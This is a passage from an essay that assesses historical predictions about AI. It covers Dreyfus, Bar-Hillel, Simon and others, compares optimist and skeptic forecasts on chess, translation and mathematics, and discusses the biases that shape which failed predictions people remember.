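The quotation spread quickly anyway. Dreyfus (1972) reported in *What Computers Can't Do* that "several distinguished computer scientists" had predicted such a machine in three to fifteen years. He had merged the quotation with the other researchers' request for 15 years, and so presented a remark that one man denied making as the view of a group.

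### Shannon, Licklider and McCarthy

Some of the best-informed people of the period belonged to neither camp. At a panel in 1961, Shannon described a chart on which his friend, the mathematician Ed Moore, had arranged computer scientists by their views. They ranged from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who felt that computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly toward the believers' end. Shannon suspected that many of the disagreements arose because people failed to distinguish the computers then in use, the experimental programs and the machines of later generations, a distinction on which many disputes about old forecasts still depend.

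In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon argued that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he said the imitation would be slow, and someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He thought recognizing patterns and translating languages might therefore need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a function that was easy to describe. This describes modern neural networks well. But these networks run on digital computers, so they did not require a new type of machine, although chips that perform many operations in parallel made them practical.

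In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers should work as partners until machines could think on their own. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps fifteen years for the partnership, but that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

McCarthy gave a similar range in 1977. He said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years". Nobody can show before 2477 that this forecast was too optimistic. McCarthy didn't say how likely he thought each part of the range was. If he considered 5 to 50 years as likely as 50 to 500, his even-odds date was 2027, which looks very good today. But a 1978 article reports him giving the same range for domestic robots, which suggests that he was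 just admitting he didn't know.

McCarthy may also have come to this view late. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006, McCarthy said that AI had proved harder than the Dartmouth group thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like those of Simon and Minsky.

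### Taube, Lighthill and the claim that machines never will

In his 1950 paper, Turing answered several objections that skeptics would raise for decades. One is that Gödel's theorem and related results limit what machines can do. Turing agreed that any given machine must get some questions wrong or fail to answer them. But he replied that nobody had proved people are free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has beaten only that machine, while another may be cleverer.

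A second objection is that a machine will never do some particular thing, such as learn from experience, tell right from wrong or do something really new. People seldom gave reasons for this. Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each of which served a narrow purpose. He linked many of those machines' limits to their very small storage. His explanation also fits some later skeptics, who judged all computers by the ones they knew.

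Mortimer Taube relied on Gödel's theorem as well as on the argument about translation. Muehlhauser objects that Taube's 1961 book never addresses the obvious reply that the human brain is intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine might be too. Taube also seems to argue that machine learning is impossible, but then admits that programs had already learned to play games such as checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters, so his low opinion is based on only part of the book. Taube did better than Simon on timing, because no machine came close to human intelligence in the next twenty years. But he deserves little credit for this, because Gödel's theorem does not explain the delay.

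People have continued to make general arguments of this sort. In 2009, for example, Bruce Edmonds based one on the "No Free Lunch" theorems. His argument rules out very little about what machines will do.

In a 1973 report for the British government on the state of AI research, James Lighthill complained that methods which worked on small problems broke down on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The report is famous mostly for its effect on funding. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, it formed the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities, and funding returned only after another official report in the 1980s. Lighthill's influence on funding doesn't show that he was right about AI's prospects. If anything, it makes his record harder to judge, because cutting funding also helps to slow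 progress.

### Dreyfus's claims, sorted by scope

Hubert Dreyfus wrote about AI in far more detail than Taube, and the scope of his claims varies from page to page. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that people process information in three ways that digital programs cannot reproduce: they keep many facts at the edge of awareness without listing them, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity until they need to resolve it.

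One of his examples was betting on a horse race. A program can consider the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility will never finish, and one that ignores some of them will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Interpreting language is circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings the program must also work out from context.

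Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers were suited to two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as tic-tac-toe. He expected them to handle the third, complex formal problems, only to a small extent. These problems included chess and proofs in branches of mathematics that have no mechanical procedure. The fourth area was everyday activity without fixed rules, such as understanding natural language, guessing riddles and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. Dreyfus wrote "None" for this area in a table of the kinds of program suited to each.

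In the 1965 text, he is fairly explicit that he meant all digital computers, not only the rule-based programs of the time. He writes in the summary that real progress in the two harder areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. In a footnote, he adds that machines able to do the everyday tasks "could not be digital computers". In the conclusion, he places his long-run hopes in "non-digital automata".

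Dreyfus's 1972 book is less consistent. In one place he says it is impossible in principle to reproduce adult everyday behavior directly with "discrete techniques", the step-by-step handling of separate symbols. In another he says only that human performance is out of reach of "presently conceivable techniques". He also considers a computer that would start like a child and become intelligent by learning. He doubts that this would work, but says the question goes beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the day.

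| Claim | Scope | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that worked in logic and simple games would not extend to everyday understanding | Rule-based programs | Held |
| The optimism of 1965 would fade as unexpected difficulties followed early success | AI research of the time | Held |
| Understanding language and recognizing distorted patterns would take machines of another kind | All digital computers | Failed |
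| The limit of what computers could do was near | All digital computers | Failed |
| A machine that used natural language would need a body | All machines | Failed |
| AI can never be completely realized | All digital computers | Still open |
| A program that ignores some relevant facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person | All digital computers | Cannot be judged |

The claims about rule-based programs held up for the reasons Dreyfus gave. Crevier wrote that the methods of the 1960s and early 1970s proved useful only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas", as one would expect if programmers could not list the relevant facts about ordinary life.

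The claims about all digital computers failed because programmers found a way to avoid making the list. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to tell it in advance that goldenrod might matter. Dreyfus's own table notes that people learn everyday skills from examples and formal ones by rule, so he had identified the approach that eventually worked but denied that a digital computer could use it. Digital computers now translate, converse and recognize faces. They have also succeeded at complex formal problems, where he expected little. They beat the best human players at chess and Go, his own examples, and an AI model helped to produce the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

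In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished a school of AI that used logic and modeled intelligence as problem solving from one that used statistics and modeled it as learning. Hubert's early arguments are much stronger against the first school. But neural networks also run on digital computers, so the distinction can't justify what he wrote in 1965.

The claim that machines would need a body is the hardest of the failed forecasts to score. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, a machine able to use natural language and recognize complex patterns would need a body "so that it could be at home in the world". Chatbots have no bodies, yet they use language well enough for hundreds of millions of people. A defender could reply that chatbots do not really use language, but Dreyfus's forecast was about performance, and no performance could refute it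 if that reply were accepted.

The claim that AI can never be completely realized is still unresolved, because no system can yet do everything a capable adult can. The last claim in the table is true but uninformative, because a person who ignores a relevant fact will also sometimes do worse than someone else.

### Muehlhauser and Papert on Dreyfus

After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, Muehlhauser firmly agreed with Crevier's history of AI, which credited Dreyfus with being right on many counts. He had not expected to be impressed by a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, and McCorduck's history had left him with the impression that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that AI researchers were right to ignore him. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to the report and had often misrepresented it when they did.

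This judgment has two weaknesses. Muehlhauser did not have time to explain his reasons in detail, and he admits that he will never know how the report reads to someone who does not know what happened next. More importantly, his narrow reading of "digital computer" is hard to reconcile with the passages about machines of an entirely different sort. Dreyfus repeated the point in a 1967 article, where he said that he was arguing against the digital computer, not every possible computer, since the brain was one. The favorable reading is right about Dreyfus's diagnosis of the programs of the 1960s but too generous about his forecast.

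The 1967 passage survives in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long, hostile reply to Dreyfus by Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT. Papert separated three claims: that AI has a limit somewhere, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He argued that the first did not matter to research unless someone could say where the limit was. Dreyfus's evidence for where it lay was that particular programs had failed, and Papert accused him of repeatedly concluding from one method's failure that no method could work.

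Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too hard for the computers of the 1960s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This criticism has held up very well, because today's neural networks depend on a scale of computing that nobody had in 1965.

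Dreyfus was closer to the truth than Papert about the pace of research. Papert denied that AI was stagnating and compared it with aviation, whose pioneers built whole airplanes while later engineers worked on specialized problems. He wrote that an amateur would mistake this maturity for a halt. Within a few years, however, most researchers had realized how hard general intelligence was, according to all the histories that Muehlhauser read. Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, yet Papert wrote that people could more easily accuse Simon of underestimating AI's potential than of exaggerating it.

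Other computer scientists were friendlier to Dreyfus. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had programmed an early Russian-English dictionary, wrote the preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book. He urged AI researchers to use the book's correct insights and fix its mistakes. He also identified the main point in dispute, which was whether slow progress was a sign of impenetrable barriers, as Dreyfus thought, or was normal for very hard problems. For digital computers in general, the second explanation has proved much better, though the work took about half a century.

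### What quotations can establish

A quotation can show what someone wrote, when, and with what qualifications if readers can check the original. Copies are less reliable, even in books that look careful. At the 1961 panel, Shannon asked whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus quoted this as a question in 1965 and marked his cuts. His 1972 book leaves the cuts unmarked and presents the question as Shannon's feeling that the computer of the future will work that way. Shannon had also said that some tasks "may require" a different type of computer, but in the book he "suggests" that the machines must be entirely different. These small changes make Shannon, who held a middle position, look like a skeptic.

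Memorable quotations from prominent figures such as Simon and Minsky can't show how common their views were. Muehlhauser found that the two did not persuade most people. Even Darrach reported that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", and the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Moore's chart might have shown how opinion was divided, but Muehlhauser did not know whether any copy still exists.

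Muehlhauser tried to judge how available the skeptical view was by asking what he would have believed at the time. He thought that with fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their hopes. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to Shannon's view. He was guessing with hindsight, but his guess is consistent with the fact that cautious statements were already in print. Surveys could help show how many researchers agreed with those statements, but the earliest Muehlhauser knew of dates from 1972, and he found no other until 2005.

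## Which failed predictions are remembered

Most of the early AI predictions that people still quote came from optimists and failed. Either optimists failed more often than skeptics, or later writers are more likely to repeat optimists' failures. To find out, someone would have to take a fair sample of old predictions from both sides and count how often later writers mention each one that failed. Published lists of failed predictions can't replace such a sample, because their inclusion rules largely determine whose failures can appear.

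### Lists of missed deadlines

Keenable's 2026 list of 23 people includes one claim per person. Each claim has to be about AI or automation, be falsifiable, and have a deadline that passed by August 28, 2026. A longer Keenable version counts every statement separately and has 44 claims by 30 people, including six claims by Elon Musk. Another Keenable version covers 29 people, and the shortest has six predictions by four people. McCreary's page of course material, *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, selects predictions that were too optimistic, as its title indicates.

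| List | Rule | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, one claim per person | Deadline has passed | 22 | 1 |
| Keenable, every claim | Deadline has passed | 42 | 2 |
| McCreary | Far too optimistic about timing or scope | 15 | 0 |

McCreary also lists a chess forecast by Ray Kurzweil that was about right, a group of forecasts of human-level AI that are still open, and Hubert Dreyfus's warning that researchers were overestimating their progress.

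The two Keenable counts agree closely, but Keenable compiled both under the same rule, so the second adds little to the first. The rule excludes predictions that something will never happen, because they have no deadline. Keenable makes an exception for Dreyfus, the only skeptic on the shorter list, and includes his argument that computers could not play competent chess as an "instructive" counterexample. The other late miss on the longer list is by Rodney Brooks, who expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020, a date Keenable could check.

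A deadline rule also excludes some skeptics who gave dates. Suppose someone wrote in 2010 that no computer would beat the best Go players before 2050. A computer did so within a decade, but the deadline is still more than twenty years away, so the prediction can't go on the list. A fairer rule would admit any prediction whose deadline has passed or that events have refuted, though a prediction that something will never happen could still enter the list only as a failure.

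Some of the entries are doubtful. The longer list includes David Levy, a chess master who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won, but Keenable explains that the list includes him because he lost later extensions of the bet. Since Levy was betting against the computers, losing was a skeptic's error, and the count should probably be 41 to 3. The lists also include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose forecast was a probability estimate. The longer list grades only the early end of the range he considered plausible. McCreary gives Legg's forecast as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and treats it as unresolved.

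Compilers can also choose which of a person's claims to grade. Keenable uses Dreyfus as an example of a skeptic who was wrong, but McCreary says Dreyfus was largely correct about the timeline. Both judgments are defensible, because Keenable's concerns chess and McCreary's concerns the general pace of research.

Other collections have no stated rule for choosing examples. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost*, which summarizes a 2021 article by business professors Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, gives only optimistic forecasts as examples of failure. One is Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which is not due yet. The Wire Science article opens with three forecasts, from 1954, 1965 and 1970, all with dates that proved too early. The last is the *Life* magazine quotation, which the article attributes to Marvin Minsky even though he denied saying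 it.

Compilers of prediction lists can set requirements other than an explicit deadline. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* accepts implicit deadlines, which lets in more claims but leaves the compiler to decide when a vague claim came due. Luu scored only settled predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron, which excluded his claim that progress toward human-level AI will never happen. Luu still found many failures, so skeptics can also have many failed predictions on record when they make checkable claims.

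There is better evidence that people inside the field remembered the early optimists' failures. According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, in the 1980s older researchers who had learned from their mistakes in the 1960s warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. In 1984, when expert systems were attracting heavy investment, Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter". However, the early predictions may be remembered as more optimistic than they were. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that early predictions are famous for absurd optimism, yet the computer scientists in the 1972 survey did not seem especially optimistic. Almost three quarters of their predictions had not been proved wrong by 2015.

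### Experts who said "impossible"

Another kind of list names experts who said something was impossible before somebody did it. The best known is in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long extracts from the book. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. After the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb conceded that flying machines might be possible but thought they could never carry a passenger in addition to the pilot.

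Clarke also examined a 1926 argument against shooting a projectile at the moon. A. W. Bickerton, a professor, calculated that each gram would need about 15,180 calories to escape the earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, had less than 1,500 calories per gram, so it could not lift even itself. Clarke found two mistakes. Bickerton judged fuels by their violence, but kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine. More importantly, the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn many tons of it near the ground to send a small load to the moon, as a Soviet rocket did in 1959.

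Clarke called errors like these failures of nerve, because the critics had the relevant facts but would not accept what they implied. He distinguished them from failures of imagination, in which someone reasons correctly but a vital fact has not yet been discovered. One example in his chapter, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy. Rutherford died in 1937, before the discovery that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. Dreyfus's 1965 claims about digital computers look more like failures of imagination. *AI prediction case study 2* notes that he did not foresee researchers finding new methods to overcome the problems he had identified.

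Clarke concluded from such cases that "a distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. This became known as his first law.

Clarke's law would seem to hold even if scientists were guessing. Unless theory settles the question first, events can only confirm an undated claim that something is possible, and can only refute a claim that it is impossible or will never happen. Clarke doesn't count the times scientists correctly rejected an idea, as they did with perpetual motion, so his examples can't show how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible.

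Clarke also wrote that his concern was with "what, not with when", the reverse of Keenable's rule. By Clarke's standard, Herbert Simon's chess forecast was a success. Keenable's rule classes the same kind of forecast as a failure and leaves out the people who said the predicted event would never happen.

The history of space flight doesn't fit neatly into either kind of list. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke correctly dated the first impact on the moon to 1959, but he put crewed satellites in 1970 and the moon landing in 1978, each about nine years too late. Most people at the time thought these dates wildly optimistic, yet even Clarke expected progress to be slower than it was. A list of missed deadlines would never include that kind of error.

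People who compile lists of failed predictions often favor one side. Clarke described himself as a propagandist for space flight and admitted that he enjoyed saying "I told you so". On a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster, a member posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions. Luu checked the list and found that one entry misstated Zitron's claim. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but the list included only the collapse.

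### How memory could favor one side

Several psychological mechanisms could make people remember one side's errors better than the other's. The experiments on these mechanisms did not use AI forecasts, so applying them here is a plausible guess.

The simplest explanation for why people remember failed predictions with deadlines is that a deadline tells them when to check. *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) reports four experiments on how well people remember events that support or contradict an expectation. People remembered the supporting events better when they did not know when events would occur, but their recall was more balanced when they did. The fourth experiment found a similar pattern in how long people spent on each kind of information.

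Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The absence of one ten years later was worth noticing only because he had set a deadline. A prediction that a computer would never win could not be proved wrong until one did in 1997, and by then people might have forgotten who had made it. The public is therefore more likely to remember optimists' failed predictions. The experiments also suggest that people who hold an undated belief, whether that machines will never think or that they someday will, tend to remember the evidence for it.

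A forecaster who stops giving dates makes later misses harder to notice. Luu reports that Zitron, after several predictions with dates, wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and then made fewer dated predictions. Luu suspects this was a reaction to being wrong so often.

A second mechanism is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three aspects, which can occur in any combination. People may misremember what they thought beforehand, believe the event was more likely than it was, or overestimate how well they could have predicted it.

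In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the chance of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true for each group, so three of the four read something false.

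Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised the average estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more learning of it changed people's estimates. It also changed which facts they considered important. Students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.11.

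In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They overestimated how likely they would have considered that outcome. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known.

The evidence since then is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three attempts to reproduce the results. A 2021 study of 890 people reproduced the second experiment's result, with an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but FORRT records attempts from 2024 and 2025 as failures. Studies with other designs also support hindsight bias, but Fischhoff's exact numbers shouldn't be applied to AI.

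Hindsight bias can work against either optimists or skeptics, depending on the outcome. Optimists look foolish when a deadline passes without the promised machine, because the failure then seems obvious, and skeptics look foolish when a machine succeeds. If this happens with AI, people's judgments of the same old forecasts should have shifted toward the optimists since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Clarke described this memory error years before Fischhoff's experiments, complaining that people who had called space flight impossible soon claimed to have said all along that it could be done. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may be unprepared for future surprises.

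A third mechanism is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. McCreary describes this as common among critics but offers no measurements. Chess is one historical example. Early researchers treated it as close to the core of human thought, and few people say that now. Another example is the ability to learn. In 1984 a *Fortune* writer whom Muehlhauser quotes argued that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs because they lacked attributes people associated with intelligence, such as the ability to learn. Today's neural networks do learn from examples, but many critics would still deny that they are intelligent.

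This habit can hide skeptics' failures. If chess never required intelligence, a skeptic who said no machine could play it well was wrong only about a game. The habit also takes credit away from optimists whose forecasts came true. But revising a standard is sometimes reasonable, because a machine's success can show that a task needed less general ability than people thought. Other claims set no standard to revise. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* criticizes a writer who claimed, without naming a task or a date, that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything.

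A fourth mechanism is the excuses people make for failed forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts' predictions for about two decades and found that those who were wrong had several ways to avoid changing their minds. They said they had almost been right, that only the timing was off, or that theirs was the right mistake to make. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

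Technology forecasters on both sides make similar excuses. Luu read many online discussions of Zitron and found defenders saying that he was "just early", which is also what optimists say about missed deadlines. Clarke used the "right mistake" defense when he said he did not regret underestimating the cost of space flight, because the true figure would have discouraged everyone. The technology columnist David Pogue put his own 2006 forecast that Apple would "probably never" make a phone on a list of mistaken dismissals, but maintained that his thinking had been right, because he knew that Steve Jobs would not accept phone companies' control over phone design.

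These examples show that forecasters make these excuses, but not that one side makes them more often. Someone who predicted that an event would happen can more easily blame the timing, since it may still happen later. A skeptic who said "never" cannot do this once a machine succeeds, and has to argue about what the success means instead. This may be why disputes over the definition of intelligence so often follow such successes.

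### Second thoughts about the optimists

Matthews, the former journalist who in 2015 dismissed effective altruists' worries about AI, wrote in 2026 that two rules of thumb had misled him. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. He had also distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination about the future, a bias he now thinks much of academia shares.

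Matthews has good reason to give up the first rule, because the institutions he relied on were no better prepared than he was. His larger conclusion, that people who predicted transformative AI a decade ago deserve much more trust, is harder to test. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met at the 2015 conference. The three he names are Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its AI model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded an AI safety laboratory. Matthews chose them because their bets on AI had succeeded, which is reasonable in an essay about his own mistake. But a fair record of the group would also have to include the attendees whose forecasts failed, including those he has forgotten.

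In a reply titled *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, who joined the effective altruism movement in about 2013, accepts that the group was right but suggests that the early warnings may have made matters worse. This argument is about the effects of the forecasts, not their accuracy.

deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, has not changed his mind. He argues that people in every era have believed they were living on the edge of a great break in history. They have been wrong each time, and each group thought it was smarter than the ones before. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will soon sweep away ordinary life. It has much less bearing on a forecast that a machine will do a particular task by a particular year, because a history of failed prophecies contains hardly any forecasts of that kind.

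Zitron's defenders often answer criticism by pointing to AI enthusiasts who were also wrong. Luu, who had published a long, unfavorable review of futurists in 2022, replied that their failures did not make Zitron any less wrong.

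## Optimists and skeptics on the same task

A fair comparison requires forecasts from both optimists and skeptics about the same task. Both groups made such forecasts for chess, translation, mathematics, driving and radiology, though they rarely chose the same deadline or scope.

### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. They had already written a chess program, NSS, with Cliff Shaw. It ran on RAND's Johnniac computer, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Hubert Dreyfus reported in 1965 that a ten-year-old novice had beaten NSS, and added that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

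Two years later Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter joked that the machine could beat Dreyfus even though a ten-year-old could beat the machine. Dreyfus's sentence described the programs of 1965 and was accurate when he wrote it. People have cited the game ever since as a refutation, but it showed only how quickly the sentence went out of date. His broader doubts about complex formal problems proved less accurate.

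When Simon and Newell's deadline passed in 1968, the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that lists AI predictions. That August, the Scottish chess champion, David Levy, bet John McCarthy and the British AI researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the leading program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½.

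Levy's longer forecasts were less successful. In 1976 he correctly predicted that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. But he also doubted that a program would become an international master before the turn of the century, and thought an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book." The program Deep Thought was playing at grandmaster strength, a level above international master, by 1988, about twelve years before the earliest date Levy thought likely for the lower title, and it beat him 4–0 in 1989.

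In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter's skeptical forecast was wrong, but its error can't be measured in years because he gave no date. Many of the early optimists had also assumed that great chess required general intelligence, but they concluded that general intelligence was near rather than that champion chess was far off.

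Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction of a computer chess champion was 29 years too early. Ray Kurzweil, another optimist, predicted in 1990 that a computer would be champion by about 1998, which was a year too late. By 1990, forecasters could follow the steady rise in chess programs' ratings, which nobody could do in 1958.

### Translation

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, describes a very small system with 250 vocabulary items and six grammar rules. The press reported that it translated more than sixty sentences, but Hutchins could find only twelve in all the accounts published at the time.

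Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three, years hence". He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. The newspapers were less careful, and one reported that computers would be translating all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years.

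The size of Dostert's error depends on how much his "functional areas" covered. From 1977, a Canadian program called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French every day. If that counts, his forecast was 18 years too early, counting from 1959. If he meant good translation of almost anything, as the newspapers understood him, it was more than 60 years too early.

The best-known skeptic was the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) begins by listing what the translator of a novel needs, including imagination and knowledge of the author's life and culture. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature and was aiming at technical prose instead.

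By 1960 he was more pessimistic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called the goal a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future." In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. People choose the enclosure at once because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

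Bar-Hillel's argument was partly a reply to Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field. Weaver suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for a reader who already knows about the world. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he said it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people also draw inferences. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorized either fact.

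Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) reported a growing view, which he shared, that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. He considered proposals to use learning machines premature at best. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with this critique and blamed "overzealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the high expectations.

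In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of scientists advising the US government, reached a similar verdict about the short term. Its chair was John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who in 1961 had declined to guess about AI's future. The committee found, in a line Muehlhauser quotes from a history of AI, that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect." That was correct, but it was a much safer claim than saying there would never be any.

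Translation programs have since caught up with professionals on many ordinary texts. At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), experts grade human and machine translations together. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in the 2022 and 2023 contests where experts marked individual errors, but for none of three in 2024. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used deliberately harder texts, but human translations still reached the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs.

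These results refute the "never" of 1962, but they do not fully refute the 1960 argument. Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, but argued that as long as they sometimes did, a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator. Such sentences still occur. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 passages that most leading systems get wrong. One reads, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three well-known systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although only men can hold the men's record.

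The best system passed roughly 40% of the hardest text examples. Contributors could submit a passage only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday quality. When Zouhar and colleagues told the systems what to watch for in each passage, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The systems therefore often have the knowledge that the 1960 argument said a computer could not be given, but fail to apply it without a hint.

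Kim and colleagues report that, depending on the contest, 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments had at least one error marked. An occasional glaring mistake by a machine therefore no longer shows that it translates worse than humans overall.

Literature is a harder case. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with versions by AI agents. In side-by-side comparisons of short passages, the readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 judgments. But after reading long excerpts, they correctly identified the AI version only 17 times out of 30, barely better than guessing. They also rated more than half of the AI excerpts highly for wanting to read on. This is good evidence that human translators of novels are still better, and also that AI can now produce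 the "acceptable" translation Time described as hopeless.

Bar-Hillel correctly argued that good translation would take knowledge of the world and that nobody could write it all down, but he wrongly concluded that this made the task impossible. Language models pick up much of that knowledge from enormous amounts of text and use the surrounding words much as Weaver had proposed.

### Mathematics

Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, but mathematicians already knew these theorems.

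Several later results could count as the event they had in mind. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP found the proof without human guidance, so a generous scorer could say the forecast was 28 years too early. The result was new, but few mathematicians would rank it among the century's important theorems.

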